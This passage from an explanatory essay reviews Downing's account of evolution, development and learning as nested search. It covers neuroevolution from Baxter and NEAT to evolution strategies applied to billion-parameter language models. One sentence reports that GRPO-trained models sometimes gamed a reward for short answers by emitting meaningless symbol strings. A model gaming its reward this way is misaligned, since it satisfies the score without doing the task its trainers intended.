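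Engineers prefer loosely connected modules, which they can design and repair one at a time. Downing argued that if intelligence requires a lot of convergence and looping, engineers may have to evolve it rather than design it.

This conclusion now looks doubtful. *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment by Clune, Mouret and Lipson in which evolution itself favoured modules. They evolved networks to recognize objects on the left and right of an eight-pixel retina. In one condition, the length of the wiring also affected selection a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations, these networks were more modular than those selected only for performance, and many performed better. Modular networks also needed fewer generations to adapt to a new task. But the task divided naturally into left and right, and signals in these networks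 could travel only forwards, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks with loops.

Engineers can also build tangled systems without evolving them. They choose a network's general layout and then use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces error. Erden and Faltings complain that the resulting networks are monolithic and very hard to take apart. So Downing may be right about what brains need, but evolution is not the only way to produce it.

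### From movement to thought

Downing also adopted a bold idea from the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás, that thought grew out of the control of movement. He used "encephalization" for the process by which the brain takes over something that originally happened elsewhere. (Biologists usually use the word for an increase in brain size relative to the body.)

On this account, early muscle cells coordinated through direct electrical connections, which can produce waves of contraction but not the movements needed to play the piano. Spinal neurons later took over control, followed by higher brain regions, which can reach distant muscles separately and with different delays. Llinás believed that the old muscle rhythms survive as a 40-hertz rhythm in the thalamus that binds mental activity together. Downing summed up the idea as "Thought is encephalized motricity", motricity being the capacity for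 movement.

The sea squirt illustrates the link between brains and movement. Its larva swims, but the adult settles in one place and digests much of its brain. This suggests that the animal needs a brain mainly to move. The example doesn't show that human thought is a form of movement, and the claim about the thalamus is much more speculative than the claim about muscles.

Clark's term "cognitive incrementalism" refers to the broader view that full cognition comes from gradual additions to basic sensing and acting. Downing became more cautious about this view after 2004. In the abstract of his *Neuroscientific implications for situated and embodied artificial intelligence* (2007), he calls the transfer of skill to cognition "non-trivial", and by 2012 he had rejected the simplest form of the argument.

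The cerebellum and basal ganglia, which handle much of skilled movement, have many parallel pathways but few excitatory loops. They can link a situation to a suitable action but are poorly equipped to link one situation to another. The hippocampus and cortex have more of these loops and can link situations to each other. Downing therefore thought these regions added new abilities and did not simply make the older knowledge conscious. Someone who can recall the fourth line of a song only by singing the first three has the older, one-way kind of knowledge.

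Downing proposed navigation as the bridge. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. As a rodent runs down a corridor, brain rhythms activate the cells for upcoming places one after another, 10 to 25 milliseconds apart. These gaps are short enough for Hebbian learning to join several of the cells into a group, even if the animal takes much longer to reach the places.

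Place cells can also generalize. In a corridor, different cells may represent the same spot depending on which way the animal is running. In an open arena, after enough exploration, one cell comes to represent the spot from every direction. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki compared this to forming a concept, which a person can reach by many lines of thought. The comparison is plausible, but a place is far simpler than a concept such as justice, and the same cells could support both navigation and concept formation without one ability having developed from the other.

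### Are all three processes search?

Search, in Downing's sense, requires candidates and a way to test them. Evolution has both, and so does reward learning. For example, a player learning to throw tries different throws and keeps the ones that work.

Development is harder to describe as search than evolution or learning. When a young neuron migrates along a glial fibre to its layer, there are no rival candidates to compare. The process is more like following a recipe. Even Downing's slides define development as a "non-trivial genotype-to-phenotype translation", which does not sound like a search.

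The wiring stage comes closer to search. In *Brain Evolution and Development*, Cziko quotes a passage according to which each cortical neuron has about 10,000 synapses, which multiply in waves from birth to puberty. Erden and Faltings explain that the brain first makes too many connections and later prunes the weaker ones. The extra connections are the candidates, and activity tests them. But selection may not fully explain the wiring. Downing's second book has sections on both neural selectionism and neural constructivism, the view that experience also builds new structure.

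Hebb's rule fits awkwardly with the idea of learning as search. Shift's connection grew by 0.1 each time without the player's brain trying out other values. Gradient descent similarly calculates which way to change each weight. Erden and Faltings regard gradient descent as selection from a large initial supply of random weights, but they acknowledge that nothing renews the supply. It resembles selection even less than this suggests, because it can give a weight a value that was never in the initial supply. Evolution also copies its successful candidates, with variations. Theorists have proposed ways for patterns in the brain to copy themselves, but nobody has firmly identified one.

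"Search" covers several different mechanisms, and the word might be too broad to explain anything. One could also say that a ball rolling into a valley searches for the lowest point. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, call evolution "a blind fitting process" and ask whether brains learn by similar brute force. The parallel is useful, but it doesn't establish that evolution and learning work in the same way.

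Growth is best treated as part of evolution's search, not as a separate search of equal standing. Mutation changes the genome, growth builds an animal from it, and the animal's life tests the result. Smaller searches during growth help by fitting the animal's parts together before that test.

Erden and Faltings describe how a limb starts with only the precursors of bone and skin, and the other tissues then form around them in response to their signals. If a new limb instead needed separate, matching mutations for bone, muscle, nerves and blood vessels, each with a chance of one in a thousand, the chance of getting all four at once would be one in a trillion. If the other tissues adapt to the bone, one mutation may be enough. An experimenter could test this explanation by stopping the other tissues from adapting. A change to the bones should then no longer produce a working limb.

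Brains could benefit in the same way. If a mutation enlarges one region, competing axons can connect the extra neurons and learning can put them to use. As the anthropologist Terrence Deacon put it, "Evolution builds brains using evolution itself as a design tool" (quoted in *Evolution Within the Body*).

Wright and Bourke (2025), in *Minimization of prediction errors during cerebral embryogenesis and the emergence of agency*, hypothesize that the embryonic brain minimizes prediction errors as it grows. If they are right, much more of development would include its own test, and Downing's description of evolution, development and learning as searches would be closer to literally true.

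Nested search explains adaptation better than it explains intelligence. Evolution and development produced the sea squirt, which does well with very little brain for most of its life. Whether the search leads to intelligence depends on whether a brain's benefits in an animal's environment outweigh the resources it uses.

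## Evolving artificial neural networks

Downing devotes the eleventh chapter of the book to neuroevolution, the use of evolutionary algorithms to design or tune artificial neural networks. Its attraction is that a programmer can reward any ability that a program can score, whereas natural selection favors survival, which often takes very little intelligence.

In *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (2025, a reissue of a 1992 paper), Baxter evolved small networks that could learn. Each successful network had five units, with one input, one output and three others. Its genome was a string of 79 bits. For each of the 25 ordered pairs of units, three bits specified whether a connection existed, whether it could learn and, if not, whether it was positive or negative. The last four bits specified a learning rule, which set each learnable connection according to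 whether the two units it joined were on or off.

The program decoded each genome into a network, trained it by giving it the right output for each input, then tested it without those outputs and counted its mistakes. The tasks were to copy the input, reverse it, stay on or stay off. A network that made $N$ mistakes out of a possible 32 scored $1/(1+N)$, so a network with no mistakes scored 1 and one with three scored 0.25.

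Genomes with higher scores were more likely to become parents. The program cut two parents at the same random point, swapped the ends, and flipped each bit with 1% probability. The offspring replaced all but the best few of the 8,192 genomes, and the cycle repeated.

Four of five runs produced a perfect learner. The fastest took 35 generations and tested fewer than 300,000 of about $6 \times 10^{23}$ possible genomes. All five runs arrived at Hebb's rule, one of the 16 rules that four bits can encode. If every rule were equally good, the chance of this would be about one in a million.

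In an earlier version, the program always presented the lessons in the same order, and the networks that evolved could learn only in that order. Baxter had to vary the order to get general learners.

### Blueprints, recipes and 100 million weights

Baxter used a direct encoding, in which each connection has its own genes. This scales poorly because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of units. A fully connected network of 10,000 units has up to 100 million weights, and Baxter's scheme would need 300 million bits to describe it.

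Mutation becomes a problem in large genomes. At a rate of 1% per bit, a 79-bit genome gets about 0.8 mutations per offspring, but a 300-million-bit genome would get three million, enough to wreck almost any working network. Lowering the rate to one mutation per offspring would avoid the damage, but trying each single-bit change once would take 300 million offspring, or about 37,000 generations at Baxter's population size.

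An indirect encoding describes how to grow the network. In 1990 Hiroaki Kitano evolved sets of rules, each rule replacing one symbol with a two-by-two block of symbols. The table of connections starts as a single symbol, and each round of replacement doubles its width and height. After 14 rounds it has 16,384 rows, more than enough for 10,000 units, but the genome holds only the rules. Kitano's networks then learned by backpropagation, and Downing credited him as the first to combine evolution, development and learning.

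Nature has to use recipes because the human genome has far too few genes to specify each neuron separately. Downing's figures in 2004 were 100 billion neurons in a human brain and 30,000 to 40,000 genes (current estimates are nearer 20,000 genes). But a recipe makes regular patterns easy to produce and exceptions harder. It also makes the effects of mutation less predictable, since changing a rule that acts early can alter the whole network.

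In 1994, Karl Sims showed that a genetic recipe could produce both a body and its neural controller. His virtual creatures were made of jointed blocks in a simulated physical world. The genome was a small graph whose nodes described body parts, and a loop in the graph could repeat a part, as in a row of limbs. The same graph specified the neural controllers. Sims selected creatures for swimming, walking or beating an opponent to a cube, and many of them moved in ways nobody had designed. Downing called this work "truly extraordinary".

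NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, uses a direct encoding but lets the network grow over the generations. Evolution starts with inputs connected straight to outputs, and mutations add connections and units. This keeps the early search small but makes it harder to combine two parents. If one parent's hidden units are in the order A, B, C and the other's are in the order C, B, A, swapping the ends can produce A, B, A, which lacks C. NEAT therefore numbers every new gene and lines up genes with matching numbers before combining two parents. It also makes networks compete mainly with similar ones, so that a new structure has time to improve.

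HyperNEAT (2009) combines NEAT with an indirect encoding. NEAT evolves a small network that takes the positions of two units in a larger network as input and outputs the weight between them. For example, if the small network computes a weight that falls with distance, that pattern can set all 100 million weights in the larger network, and it still applies if the engineer adds more units. A few connections that break the pattern are much harder to encode.

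### What TRIDAP found

TRIDAP, Downing's 2004 program, could evolve either blueprints or recipes. Each run had 1,000 genomes of 300 or 500 bits, and the target was a string of 20 or 40 positions. Downing ran each case 50 times, with up to 50 generations per run for the short targets and 100 for the long ones. The table shows how many runs reached the top score for the short targets, or nearly the top score for the long ones. Downing counted a solution as a recipe if growth took at least five steps for the short targets, or ten for the long ones.

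| Target and method | 20 positions | 40 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0101..., all three processes | 50 (42 recipes) | 50 (all recipes) |
| 0011..., all three processes | 27 (1 recipe) | 41 (all recipes) |
| Every other position random, all three processes | 30 (3 recipes) | 46 (all recipes) |
| Fully random, all three processes | 31 (1 recipe) | 0 |
| Every other position random, evolution alone | 3 | 0 |

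Blueprints usually did better on short targets because evolution could fill in 20 positions sooner than it could find a good recipe. Recipes did better on long targets, except where the target had no regularity.

Downing also tried the partly random long target with learning but no growth, and no genome scored above zero in 50 runs. A genome could score only if every position was either right or open to guessing. If each position was set at random to 0, 1 or "open", the chance of this was $(2/3)^{40}$, or about one in 11 million. A growth rule can fill the whole string with open positions at once. Even with a million guesses, such a string has only about one chance in a million of matching the target, but this gives it a slightly positive score, and selection can start from there.

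Hinton and Nowlan had built in this help by making half of all positions open at the start. Downing objected that learning often takes a lot of resources, so a model should not build in a bias towards it. His objection is fair, although learning took almost no computation in his own program, which usually calculated the chance of success without making the guesses.

The lack of a penalty for learning also explains why the second phase of the Baldwin effect, in which learned behaviour becomes innate, often stalled. For a string with 18 open positions, a million guesses find the target about 98% of the time. Fixing those positions in the genome brings almost no further benefit, so selection hardly favours it.

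The results didn't remove Downing's main doubt. No gene specifies a particular chess opening, so a player's knowledge of that opening can't be encoded in the genome. Downing suggested that evolution might instead alter the concentration of some neurotransmitter across the basal ganglia, which could make children better at learning sequences in general. In a later paper, *Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect*, he still called the effect "very plausible, but unproven".

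*Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021) supports this more general version. In these simulations, evolution shaped the bodies, and each creature had to learn to control its body without inheriting its parents' learned weights. Creatures could still inherit bodies that made walking easier to learn, and later generations learned faster.

Learning can also change where evolution ends up. In *How learning can change the course of evolution*, Aguilar, Bennati and Helbing (2019) simulated foragers whose food supply changed with the seasons. Foragers that were better at finding one food were worse at finding another. With learning, evolution could settle on genes that did not match the learned behaviour. In TRIDAP, by contrast, the genes and the learner had the same fixed target, so learning could affect the speed of evolution and the type of genome but not the goal.

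### The price of three processes

On his research page, Downing warned that the computing demands of evolution, development and learning are "multiplicative, not additive". For example, if a network takes 1 second to grow and 10 seconds to learn, evolving a population of 100 over 500 generations would occupy one processor for over six days. Repeating the run 50 times, as Downing did with TRIDAP, would take about 318 days.

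More processors make a run much faster, because they can simulate the lifetimes of the networks in one generation at the same time. With 100 processors, a single run would take about an hour and a half. But the total computation stays the same, and gradient descent could use all of it to train one much larger network.

### The case against backpropagation

In his 2014 lectures, Downing gave four reasons to look beyond backpropagation. It needs known correct answers, it gets stuck in local optima, it handles networks with loops poorly, and brains probably don't use it. Networks trained with gradients have since come to lead AI, but some of his objections have held up better than others.

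The need for correct answers proved a much smaller obstacle than Downing expected. Networks can learn by prediction without a teacher, an approach he turned to in *Gradient Expectations*, and backpropagation can also work from rewards. In GRPO, a common way to fine-tune language models, a model gives several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and backpropagation makes the answers that scored above average more likely. Someone still has to define the score, but evolution also needs one.

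A network gets stuck when every small change to its weights makes it worse, although much better weights exist elsewhere. This is less of a problem in large networks. As a crude simplification, suppose that at a flat point each direction is equally likely to raise or lower the error. With ten directions, the chance that all of them raise it is about one in a thousand, and with a thousand directions it is practically zero. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, count the need for so many spare weights as a weakness. The spare weights do take a lot of computation, but they work, and evolution can also get stuck on a local fitness peak.

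Downing's argument about loops was stronger. Backpropagation trains a looping network by tracing the error back through every time step, and the error signal shrinks or grows along the way. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, only about 0.003% is left after 100 steps. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold. Engineers found partial remedies, but the transformer, the design behind most large language models, largely avoids the problem by processing a whole passage at once during training. A language model does loop when it writes, since each word becomes part of the next input, but its usual training on text doesn't have to trace errors through that loop.

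The biological objection to backpropagation still holds. To adjust one weight, the algorithm uses information about weights further along the network, which a synapse has no obvious way to get. Baxter made the same point in 1992. An engineer can ignore this, but Downing wanted to explain brains, and the success of backpropagation in computers does not show that brains use anything like it.

### Evolution with billions of weights

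Neuroevolution has meanwhile reached networks far larger than those of 2015, mostly through evolution strategies. These work with one network at a time. The program makes $N$ copies, adds random noise $\sigma\varepsilon_n$ to the weights $\theta$ of each, and scores them. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that helped:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n \varepsilon_n$$

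Here $R_n$ is the score of copy $n$ relative to the others, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A weight goes up if copies with a higher value of it tend to score above average, and no step requires tracing errors backwards.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tuned all the weights of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies at a time. They tested only one kind of puzzle, reaching a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5% correct, while the best reinforcement learning result was 32.5%. Across seven models, evolution's average gain was 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The choice of settings did not favour evolution, because Qiu and colleagues used one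 set for evolution but searched for good settings for reinforcement learning on each model.

They also rewarded models only for short answers. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the reward included a large enough penalty for drifting from the original model. Evolution did not, perhaps because it favours weights that still score well when noise is added, which would rule out a trick that depends on very exact weights.

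It is surprising that 30 copies are enough. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how accurately such a method estimates the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement. For one 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights, and assuming that the score changes linearly near the current weights, the method needs about 17 million random directions to bring the expected squared error down to the squared size of the gradient. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient for a batch of examples in one backward pass. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may depend on relatively few directions. If so, evolution is benefiting from the earlier gradient training.

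Training from scratch seems to need far larger populations, and noise for every weight in every copy takes a lot of memory. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) therefore built each table of noise from two short lists. A 4,096-by-4,096 table then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 17 million. Each change is simpler as a result, but many of them added together can still produce a complicated one. The method, EGGROLL, is a kind of indirect encoding applied to the mutation instead of the network. It made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations.

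Sarkar and colleagues used evolution, with populations of up to 1,048,576, to train a small looping language model that uses only integers. It reached 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with backpropagation. This is good evidence that evolution can train a type of network that is poorly suited to backpropagation. But the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, not the more effective variants that engineers normally choose, and good language models score below 1.

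Kaya and Hashemi found that EGGROLL's shortcut can, in a specially constructed case, push a network away from the best solution. The extra sampling noise, however, is under 0.1% for a table of that size. Their improved version tests each random change once instead of in both directions and compares it with the rest of the population. Given the same time, it beat EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and was never significantly worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 14.1 points higher than with EGGROLL. These results do not show how evolution compares with backpropagation.

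Evolution strategies are not quite the kind of evolution Downing had in mind, because they keep the network's layout fixed, include no growth process, and come close to estimating a gradient by trial and error. They support his belief that search without backpropagation can train networks, but not his belief that evolution must design them.

### What happened to development

*Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) covers more than weight tuning. Miikkulainen (2025, *neuroevolution book*) announced the free online edition of this MIT Press textbook in November 2025, and the print edition (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is scheduled for October 2026. The preface recommends neuroevolution for problems with unclear goals, rare rewards and changing conditions. Risi, Tang and colleagues are hardly neutral, and Miikkulainen also worked on NEAT and on the study with 30 copies.

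The table of contents shows how the field has adapted. It includes growing networks from a genome, but also evolving prompts for language models, merging existing models, and searching for network layouts whose weights gradient descent then trains. Layout search is the closest of these to Downing's programme, because evolution chooses the structure and learning sets the weights within it. Much of the rest applies evolution to models that gradient descent has already trained.

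Downing's argument that engineers would need evolution to lay out large networks is the most dated part of his case. Engineers designed the transformer by hand, as a block of layers that they could stack dozens of times. But this design is a compact recipe, like a genome that repeats a body segment, so his point about representation has held up well.

Erden and Faltings want to take more than repetition from development. They complain that a network often loses what it learned from an old task when it learns a new one. Suppose one task needs a weight of 1 and another needs −1. Training on both together may leave the weight near 0, which suits neither, and training on them in turn overwrites the first value. Animals often avoid such compromises through gene regulation, as when some butterflies develop different wing colours in different surroundings. Erden and Faltings propose learning systems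 that can add similar switches, so that they keep both values and the situation determines which one they use.

They do not think such a system has to grow from an evolved genome. They write that evolving systems this way still takes a lot of computation and has not yet shown a clear advantage over designing a good learner directly.
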